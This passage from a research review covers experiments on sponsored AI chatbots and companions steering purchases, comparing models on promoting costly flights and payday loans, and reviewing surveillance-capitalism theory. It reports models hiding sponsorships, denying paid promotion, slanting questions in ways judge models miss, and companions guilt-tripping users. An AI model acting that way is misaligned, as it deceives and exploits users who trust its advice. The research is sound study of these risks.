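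The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions and by 3.2 points with chat placement, but hardly at all with the search page. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout, which suggests that the labels lacked information they would have wanted.

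After the experiments, the researchers found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the price instead. This should not have affected the results, because participants made their choices expecting to receive a book.

A typical participant finished in about 11 minutes, and a poor choice would have meant a few hours of dull reading. Participants had no history with the chatbot and no attachment to it, and its only information about them was what they had just typed. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated conversations could make people more trusting or more sceptical. Their chatbots were also at a disadvantage because they had to promote books at random, whereas a real sponsor would promote books that suited the reader.

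### Who noticed, and did labels help?

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which products they thought the system favoured. Each person's score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing. With active persuasion, only 22% of people noticed any bias, but about 80% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the average score of 17.9% in the table.

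People failed to spot the promoted products mainly because they did not suspect bias. Those who did could usually tell what the chatbot was promoting, even when it concealed the promotion. In the concealed version, 15% of people noticed bias, and they were right about 68% of the products they named.

When the chatbot hid its persuasion, it kept only about 40% of the advantage that open persuasion had over chat placement, largely because it praised the sponsored books less and described the others more fairly. An operator might still accept the weaker effect, since fewer users would discover that their companion was selling to them and leave.

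The label cut the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Labels may still help, since the margins of error suggest the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a slight rise. The unlabelled version ran in January and the labelled one in February, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. But even a 12-point drop would leave almost half of the labelled group choosing sponsored books, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

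A likely reason is that the models used almost the same tactics with the label as without it. They sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A "Sponsored" tag also warns readers about only one book, and doesn't show them that the chatbot has undersold the other four.

The detection score of 35% in the labelled version seems surprisingly low for people who had been warned and could see the labels. Some of them may have known which books were sponsored but not counted open advertising as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

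Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, tested ads in everyday tasks instead of shopping. They recruited 179 Americans to spend about half an hour using a chatbot for tasks like meal plans and cover letters, supposedly to assess its personality. The software assigned each request a topic, built a profile of the user's interests and personality from the chat, and picked a product at random from a list of ten for that topic. It then prompted the model, GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, to work the product subtly into its reply. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and others saw ads with a "Sponsored" link at the bottom of the reply.

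The chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation. Between 67% and 88% of the people who got ads, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Others mistook the advertisers' links for references and thought they made the answers better sourced. In one cover letter for a teacher, the chatbot wrote that the applicant had made classroom materials with Canva, a design program it was advertising, so anyone who used that draft would have passed the ad on to an employer.

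Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled. Tang and colleagues compared groups of only about 30 people and measured opinions, not purchases. Still, the results give an operator no reason to expect complaints about ads that users don't recognise.

About half of the people in the labelled groups never noticed the "Sponsored" link, and only a handful clicked it. Many more, about 18, asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no. Asking is natural in a conversation, but the operator has told the system that answers to advertise.

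Other experiments with labels have had mixed results:

- *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot. Labels, one of which warned that it might agree with users who were wrong, changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.
- *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less on policy issues when they learned beforehand that it intended to persuade them. About 98% of the people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label that says only this can add little.
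- *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites 2019 research in which customers bought less when they learned early on that the seller was a bot.

Both positive results involve disclosures made early in the conversation. Timing cannot fully explain them, because Salvi and colleagues also warned people in advance. A warning may be easier to use in an argument about policy, where listeners can keep their original view. A shopper who must choose from a list still depends on the chatbot's descriptions.

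Software can catch some of the advertising that people miss. Qiu and Mei cite a 2024 experiment in which trained classifiers identified ads inserted into generated text with few errors. The experiment does not show that software could detect subtler steering, such as faint praise for a competitor.

### Which models favour the sponsor?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site. In the system prompt, they asked each model to prioritise certain airlines but left it free to decide. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

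Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time on average. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. When a customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, Grok 4.1 Fast always brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of cases. In about 65% of the cases where models mentioned the alternative, they did not disclose that it was sponsored.

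In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". The table compares five of the models. Its ranges cover richer and poorer customers, and replies with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Mentioned the sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
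|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

None of the five models did well on every measure. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely to recommend the expensive flight and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed sponsorship most often but also promoted sponsored products most strongly. An operator or regulator that tested only one of these behaviours could easily misjudge which model is safe.

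The payday loan result is most relevant to companions, whose users may be desperate enough to accept bad help. The models did not have to recommend a loan and could judge whether one would benefit the user, but most of them suggested one anyway.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the price, duration or stopovers of either flight. The chatbots in the e-book experiments also rarely made things up. In both sets of experiments, most of the influence came from what the models recommended, emphasised and left out, so a rule against false advertising would miss it.

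The models also recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of customers whose job or circumstances suggested wealth, compared with 49% of poorer customers. This shows that models adjust how hard they sell to what they infer about a person, even without instructions to do so. The difference might seem considerate, since rich customers can better afford to overpay. However, when a customer had only enough money for the cheap ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

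Most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when the system prompt told them to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did the opposite, recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. An operator that wants to protect its users would therefore have to test how its own model responds to such an instruction.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the more restrained models in the flight test. Both were also used in the e-book experiments, where Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models in how often they persuaded people. The instructions probably explain the contrast between the two tests, because the travel site only made a suggestion, whereas the bookshop told its chatbots to persuade. A model's restraint may therefore do little to protect users when an operator gives a direct order, at least when the product is as harmless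 as a novel.

Disclosure can also fail before an ad reaches the model. AI agents fetch information from outside tools, and a few of those tools insert ads into what they return. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found ads on fewer than 1% of reachable public tool servers. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads examined carried an explicit sponsored label, and users learn of that label only if the model passes it on.

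### Asking for a comparison

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment and also tested something customers could try themselves. They could test only two of the original 23 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so they added ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The main pattern held, with the ten added models recommending the more expensive sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and all ten doing so more often for richer customers. In the payday loan test, the two OpenAI models mentioned payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted mentions by keyword search, which also picks up occasional warnings against a lender, but they estimate that this inflated the figures by less than 2%.

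They then added one of four short requests to the customer's message:

| What the customer added | Dearer flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Dearer flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
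| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The request for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. On GPT-4o, a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer was much less effective, cutting the rate from 45% to 26%. But the table itself may have contributed little, because the same request told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked almost as well without a table. Maier and colleagues did not test a table on its own. It is safer to conclude that a customer who states a clear criterion gives the model little opportunity to favour a sponsor.

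This defence would be harder to use with a companion. The flight customer had a complete list of options and a simple way to rank them. Someone who tells a companion that she cannot sleep has neither, and she may not realise that she is making a purchase decision. If she did ask for a table, the companion would choose what went into it. Asking for a table also helps only people who suspect a conflict of interest, and most people in the e-book experiments did not.

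In both flight studies, another language model judged what the replies recommended. Maier and colleagues also showed that the exact percentages depend heavily on which model is the judge. When they gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, the judges classified 47%, 65% and 71% as sponsored recommendations. In their first attempt, one judge ran out of space before it could answer, which made the rate look like 4.7%. The effect of the customer's requests barely depended on the judge, so it is more trustworthy than any single model's score. Judges agreed least about whether a reply had concealed a sponsorship, so those figures need the most caution.

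### Steering with a question

The flight studies covered no models from the second half of 2026. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Jiapeng Li (2026) ran a small test on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol. The model only asked a simulated shopper one question about her preferences. A separate recommender, which had no information about the sponsorship, then chose between two products based on her answer.

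When the model asked neutral questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. The share was the same when the system prompt mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but told the model to stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the prompt told the model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. With that prompt, 12 of the 40 choices became worse for the shopper and none became better.

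In one example, a shopper is asked whether comfort or battery life matters more to her in headphones. She truthfully says comfort, and the recommender picks the more comfortable pair, which is sponsored. But she cares most about a third feature, which she is never asked about and on which the other pair is far better.

The mild prompt had no effect, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that newer models resist sponsors in general. A model has less room to favour a sponsor when choosing a question than when writing a recommendation, and Li tested only one model on simple invented products.

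The stronger prompt produced steering that would be very hard to catch. A judge model reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said. It detected the problem only when it also assessed whether the questions covered the important differences between the products. An investigator who checked only a companion's recommendations could therefore miss the steering.

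## Do emotional knowledge and attachment make steering stronger?

A companion may steer users more strongly if it knows their feelings or they are attached to it, but nobody has shown this for purchases. In the largest trials of AI persuasion, giving a chatbot information about the person it was talking to added less than half a percentage point to its effect. Companions can make people more attached and keep them chatting after they say goodbye, and chatbots with hidden aims can change what people choose. But no published experiment appears to have measured what people buy on the advice of a companion they are attached to.

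### Does it help to know the person?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Facebook. In 2017, the psychologist Sandra Matz and her co-authors published three field experiments with ads that reached more than 3.5 million people. They wrote versions of the ads for different personalities and estimated people's personalities from the pages they had liked. Ads that matched a person's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than other ads.

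The main objection is that Facebook did not assign viewers to ads at random. When an advertiser runs two ads, the platform's software shows each one to the people it predicts will respond. If a party-themed ad for extraverts reaches more people who were about to buy make-up anyway, it will sell more make-up even if matching ads to personality has no effect. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) demonstrates this problem with simulations and a real ad test. Such a test may still be useful to an advertiser because it can predict which ad will do better on the same platform, but it cannot establish that the match caused the sales.

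Evidence from outside Facebook also favours tailoring, at least for short written messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than untailored ones. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political ads tailored to people's personality kept a persuasive advantage even when pop-ups warned people about the tailoring.

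The advantage of having personal information nearly disappears in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of them instructed to change the person's mind. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their stated reasons for it. Others were also trained on details such as age, gender and party, or used those details to pick the most promising reply. On a 100-point scale of agreement, this information increased the models' persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1.

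By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6 points. This 2.3-point gain was about five times the gain from personal information. The models' claims were not always true, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

One explanation is that people respond to the same argument in similar ways, so knowing who is listening helps little. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that targeting works only if different groups respond differently to the same message, and that researchers dispute how often they do.

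These results may underestimate what a companion could do with emotional data. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models opinions and demographic details, whereas a companion may know what a user is afraid of and which of its past messages moved her. The models without a profile could also adapt to what the person wrote during the chat, so the trials measured what stored information adds to a conversation. A user who is upset may tell a companion most of what a sponsor needs during the conversation itself.

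*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* tested memory in conditions closer to companionship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly decided whose AI could use the earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory of them at 84 out of 100 when it could use those chats and 33 when it could not. But memory did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it raised ratings of how much the AI seemed like a friend by only 3 points out of 100.

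An AI could also seem to know people without remembering anything about them. When the AI had no access to earlier chats, participants with a warm, sociable version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one. An operator may therefore get part of the benefit of knowing its users by making the companion friendlier.

### Can design create attachment?

The same trial suggests that it can, though the effects after a month were modest. The researchers made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal calculations. The warm versions' replies included jokes, expressions of feeling and claims of personal experience.

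People who talked to a warm version of the AI felt 10 points more understood than those who talked to a cold version, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. Of the study's measures, reliance comes closest to what a sponsor would want. Conversation topic affected reliance more than warmth did. Participants assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those assigned to politics, and the gap widened over the month.

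Attachment grew even as people enjoyed the warm versions less. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the same weeks. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that this would happen to one more person for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. An operator that expected customers to leave once they stopped enjoying its product would misjudge these users.

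Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version rather than the warmest, and the researchers found that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level. Warm versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about 6 points. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) likewise reports that emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it.

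Long-term users may be much more attached than anyone in the trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. The trial shows that design can increase attachment and reliance, but not that either increases sales, because it offered participants nothing to buy.

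### What happens when users say goodbye?

Companions' replies to goodbyes provide the best evidence that emotional appeals change what users do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations. The software can use a goodbye to detect that a user is about to leave, which is valuable to an operator that earns more from longer sessions.

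The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times on each app. They judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation.

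Published figures for the overall share differ. An early version of the paper gave 43%, while the later working paper gives 37.4%, although its closing discussion still describes it as "nearly half". Harvard VPAL's April summary, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), puts it at "over one-third", so 37.4% is the figure to use. It is the average for the five apps that manipulated users, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

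The audit is probably better evidence of how these apps usually behave than of how they use emotional data. The companions had only four messages in which to learn about their "user". The most common tactic, about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also do. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, many of which other users may have written. The replies could come from the operator's instructions, the character's description or the model's training, and the audit's results cannot show which.

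The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results.

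| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
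| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did. The often-quoted finding that such replies increase engagement "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages sent after the hint. The multiple is large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost none. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds.

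Curiosity explains much of the hint's success. People had to reply to learn what Jessie still wanted to say, and everyone in a sample of those who replied showed curiosity. Anger also led people to write more, but not to stay longer, probably because they told the companion off and then left. One person asked, "Are you threatening me?" Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed.

Of the participants whose further messages the researchers read, 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm suggested talking again after 8 p.m.

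People who read about a companion using a more aggressive tactic, such as grabbing the user or begging, were far more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The hint did not have this effect, even though readers considered it more manipulative than a plain goodbye. An operator that tested all five tactics would therefore have good reason to keep the one that works best and annoys people least. De Freitas advises developers in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* to reconsider the tactics, or at least to use only some of them. Users have some protection, since Harvard VPAL's summary reports that people who notice the manipulation become less curious.

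None of this required attachment. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Attachment could still matter, because ten more minutes with an unfamiliar companion are unlikely to create a relationship, and a hint works through curiosity. The effect of begging should depend more on how much the user cares about the companion. In his 2026 paper, De Freitas argues that a companion that pretends to be distressed appeals to people's urge to look after others. He predicts that such appeals will work better on more attached users, and leaves this for researchers to test.

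### How attached users describe it

Users with long relationships report much stronger pressure than the experiments applied. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts. The companions coaxed users into continuing conversations, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship further without being asked. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

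Knowing that a companion is a program may not protect users from being steered. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. Some writers felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion even though they knew it was artificial. A user who feels obliged to stay because she thinks the companion would be sad might also feel obliged to buy something it asks for, though the study reports no such purchase.

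These accounts cannot show how common the problem is. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and contacted some who had already posted about their experiences. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about dependence and distress, so users with uneventful relationships were unlikely to be included.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 donated conversations from 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. In 63% of the conversations, the user showed at least one sign of relying on the companion too much, such as repeatedly seeking its support. But fewer than 10% of users' messages contained such a sign, and harm was visible in 10.5% of conversations. One sign the researchers looked for was leaving important judgements to the companion, which would make a user easier to steer. People willing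 to share intimate chats may differ from other users.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

Hidden aims can influence people even without a relationship, as the e-book experiments showed for sponsored books. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this question to choices that would harm the user. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might cost little at first but require an expensive subscription, and a harmful way of coping might be self-blame.

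Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had a secret goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, 42% of people who talked to the version with only a secret goal switched to a harmful option, compared with 13% of those who talked to the helpful one. The effect was also large in the financial problems, although the paper gives two sets of figures, 61% against 28% in its results section and 62% against 36% in its abstract.

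The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched. An operator with no expertise in manipulation may therefore only need to give a capable model a goal. Participants were also less likely to mention suspicions after discussing emotional problems than after discussing financial ones. With the chatbot that had only a secret goal, about 8% did so for emotional problems, compared with 13% for financial problems.

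The study can't show that knowing the person made steering stronger. All three versions of the chatbot, including the helpful one, had the participant's personality scores, so the comparison measures only the effect of the hidden goal. The choices were also imaginary, and the options had no brand names or real prices to pay. People may defend their own money and friendships more firmly than those of a character in a scenario.

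A much larger study had more mixed results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model secretly argued for one side of a policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, while others had instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with information slanted in the same way.

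The researchers asked participants to act on their choice with what they believed was real money:

- In the investment task, people who had talked to the model were more likely to stake a bonus on their strategy than people who had read the cards.
- In the supplement task, they were no more likely to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the product.
- In the policy task, they were no more likely to donate money, although they were more willing to sign a petition.

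The supplement result is especially relevant to the sleepless user in earlier examples because better sleep was one of the benefits on offer. A model with a hidden aim and instructions to manipulate changed more people's preference between the two supplements than the cards did, but it did not get more people to pay. This is evidence against assuming that a companion can sell anything to anyone. However, the cards were persuasive too, so the study shows only that conversation did not increase payment beyond the effect of slanted text. The participants also had no relationship with the model.

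Manipulative tactics again added little persuasive power. In the policy task, the model used them in 30% of replies when told to and in 9% when given only a hidden aim, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Counting suspicious phrases in a companion's messages would therefore be a poor way to estimate its influence. Results also varied between countries, with India differing most from the other two, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

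*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) is the nearest thing to a long-term study of a companion with hidden aims, but it is small. In it, 22 adults chatted for a month with "Day", a companion with an undisclosed goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings. When the researchers later revealed its strategies, some participants felt more in control and others were disillusioned. Day's goals concerned the conversation itself, so the study does not measure what a sponsor could achieve.

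### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure whether the same promotion sells more when it comes from a companion the user is attached to. The test would need some form of random assignment, because people who become attached may already be easier to sell to, which would bias a simple comparison with other users.

They could let people use a companion for several months and then randomly give each person advice from either that companion or an unfamiliar chatbot built on the same model. Half of each group would get advice with a sponsor's promotion and half without. Suppose the shares who buy the product are as follows:

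| Who gives the advice | Without the promotion | With the promotion | Effect of the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar chatbot | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| The user's own companion | 4% | 10% | 6 points |

In this invented example, the relationship adds 3 points to the promotion's effect. Comparing only the two groups that saw the promotion would give 5 points, which is too high because people buy more on their companion's advice even when nobody has paid for it. Detecting a 3-point difference reliably would take about 1,700 people in each of the four groups, or 6,800 in total, more than three times as many as took part in the four-week British trial.

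The same design could test the effect of emotional data. Some companions would have their real notes on the user's fears and moods, and others would have equally long notes on neutral facts, such as favourite films. If the companions with emotional notes sold more, knowing a user's feelings would be worth more to a sponsor than knowing as much about neutral facts.

Participants would have to spend money they could otherwise keep. Unlike the e-book shoppers in the study by Salvi and colleagues, they would also have to be free to buy nothing. The researchers should check a few weeks later whether people still wanted the product, and whether learning about the sponsor changed their minds. To be ethical, the experiment would need a harmless product, refunds and a full explanation afterwards. It would probably also have to exclude people in crisis, as Sabour and colleagues did, so it could underestimate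 the effect on the users who most need protection.

A large operator could answer much of this question by turning on a promotion for a random selection of its attached users and counting the sales. This would be far harder for outside researchers, who would need either months to build comparable relationships between users and a companion, or an operator willing to let them study its existing users.

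## Is this surveillance capitalism, and what exactly is wrong with it?

Parts of the AI companion business fit the theory of surveillance capitalism, which holds that firms profit by predicting and shaping people's behaviour. The theory fits well where an operator uses conversations to sell ads, but poorly where users pay for the companion themselves. It also relies on claims about the power of advertising that economists have reason to doubt. But secretly paying to influence a companion's advice would be wrong even if it rarely changed what anyone bought, because users rely on the companion's judgement without knowing about the payment.

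### Zuboff's argument

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, set out the theory in *Big other* (2015), an article about Google, and developed it in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Her argument has four main premises:

1. Firms collect more data about people's behaviour than they need to run and improve their services. Zuboff calls the excess "behavioural surplus".
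2. They turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do.
3. They sell the predictions to other businesses, mainly advertisers, who are their real customers.
4. They make the predictions more reliable by shaping the behaviour they predict.

Zuboff (2019) uses Google as her main example in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*. She recounts that the company at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted profits, and Google began using the records to match ads to users, in effect selling advertisers a forecast of who would click. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

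According to Zuboff, competition then drives firms to collect more data, then more varied data, and finally to intervene in what people do. One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that paid for their visits.

Companies analyse emotions as part of their search for more varied data, because moods can help to predict behaviour. Zuboff traces emotion analysis to Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab, who gave the field of "affective computing" its name. According to Zuboff, Picard saw that employers could use it for intrusive monitoring. Picard later became involved in Affectiva, a company that analyses emotions. Zuboff reports that by 2016 Affectiva had raised $34 million, had 1,400 brands as clients and claimed to hold 4.8 million videos of faces from 75 countries. These figures show that companies wanted emotion analysis, but they do not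 show whether it worked.

Zuboff wrote before language models made today's companions possible, but she expected conversation to become the richest source of data. "In conversation we imagine friendship," she writes, and the more people treat a device as a confidante, the more of their lives they let it record. An early example was My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that recorded children's conversations. An outside company converted the speech to text and stored the recordings, which the manufacturer's terms allowed to be used for other products and services.

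### Do companions collect more than they need?

Companions obtain far more intimate material than search engines do, and users often hand it over in plain words. But it is hard to say which of it is surplus. A search engine can answer a question without knowing that the user is divorced, whereas a good companion needs to remember the divorce. That memory is part of the service when the companion uses it to comfort the user, but it becomes surplus when the operator uses it to choose a travel ad. For companions, surplus depends more on how the operator uses the data than on how much it collects. An ad based only on the current chat needs no stored record, so it fits this part of the theory less well.

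In *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust*, Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) argue that simulated affection helps companies collect emotional data. People who see a chatbot as a friend tell it more, and people who depend on it talk to it more often and about more parts of their lives. Olof-Ors and Smit also expect two political effects: a friendly persona draws attention away from the company behind it, and attached users may resist rules that would change their companion.

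Olof-Ors and Smit's example is the backlash when Replika's maker removed erotic features in 2023, which some users compared to a lobotomy. The backlash shows how strongly users can resist a change, but the protesters knew that a company had altered their companion, so the persona had not hidden the company from them. Olof-Ors and Smit also say that companies intend these effects, but they infer this from the companies' incentives and offer no evidence from inside the companies.

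Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, thinks Zuboff gives surplus too much importance. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), he argues that a company can do harm with data even if it uses all of it to improve its product, for example by coming to dominate a market. His broader complaint is that the theory explains too little about capitalism. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, says Zuboff's book sounds "somewhat Marxish" because it deals with expropriation and economic surplus, but Morozov finds its explanation circular. Zuboff says that firms gather data because surveillance capitalism compels them to, which does little more than describe what they do. A simpler explanation is that firms seek profit and dominance, and data is one way to get them.

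Character.AI's history supports Morozov. Its computing bills exceeded its revenue, which gave it an ordinary reason to look for other income. A defender of Zuboff could reply that the pursuit of profit explains why a company wants more money, but not how it starts earning money from people who are not its users. Her theory describes that step in detail, which makes it useful even if it does not identify a new kind of capitalism.

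### Can operators predict what users will do?

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge extend the argument from behaviour to intentions. They warn that companies could use language models to infer what people plan to do and sell access to those plans before people act on them.

A companion would be well placed to do this because users tell it their plans. A woman who writes in November that she will leave her husband after Christmas reveals that she will soon need a flat and perhaps a lawyer. A letting agent might pay well to reach her before she has searched for anything. But Chaudhary and Penn describe a market that could develop, and do not show that companies already trade in intentions this way.

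Zuboff emphasizes how people write more than what they say. She describes software that infers personality from the length and complexity of sentences. In one example, IBM found that Twitter users its software rated as trusting and friendly were more likely to answer questions than those it rated as cautious and anxious. She raises few doubts about the accuracy of such ratings, but the research on emotion inference showed that language models did poorly when they rated people's personalities from interviews. A companion's operator has less need of such methods, because it can learn more from a user saying she is frightened than from counting the words in her sentence.

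Companions also fit poorly with Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalists are indifferent to what people's experiences mean to them. Google could make money from a search for funeral flowers without responding to the searcher's grief. A companion has to respond to it or the user will leave. The operator may still care only about revenue, but it has to earn that revenue with a product that seems to understand the user.

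### Who pays for the predictions?

Zuboff's theory fits dedicated companion apps worst on where their income comes from. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, note that most of these apps earn the majority of their revenue from subscriptions and that advertising is not yet a primary source. In her 2015 article, Zuboff contrasts Google with older companies such as Ford, which needed the public as both workers and customers. Companion apps that depend on subscriptions also need the public as customers.

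Muldoon and Parke explain these apps better by treating loneliness as a market. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Such a company sells the relationship directly to the user, so it doesn't need to sell predictions to advertisers. Muldoon and Parke accept that the interests of companies and users partly coincide, since people pay for a service they value. Those interests conflict when a user would be better off relying on the companion less. Their argument shows why a company might want to prevent that, but not how many users are harmed as a result.

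General assistants fit the theory better. Advertisers pay OpenAI to reach ChatGPT users, and even an ad based only on the current chat involves predicting who will respond. Meta comes closer still to what Zuboff describes, because it uses what people tell its AI to target ads in other apps.

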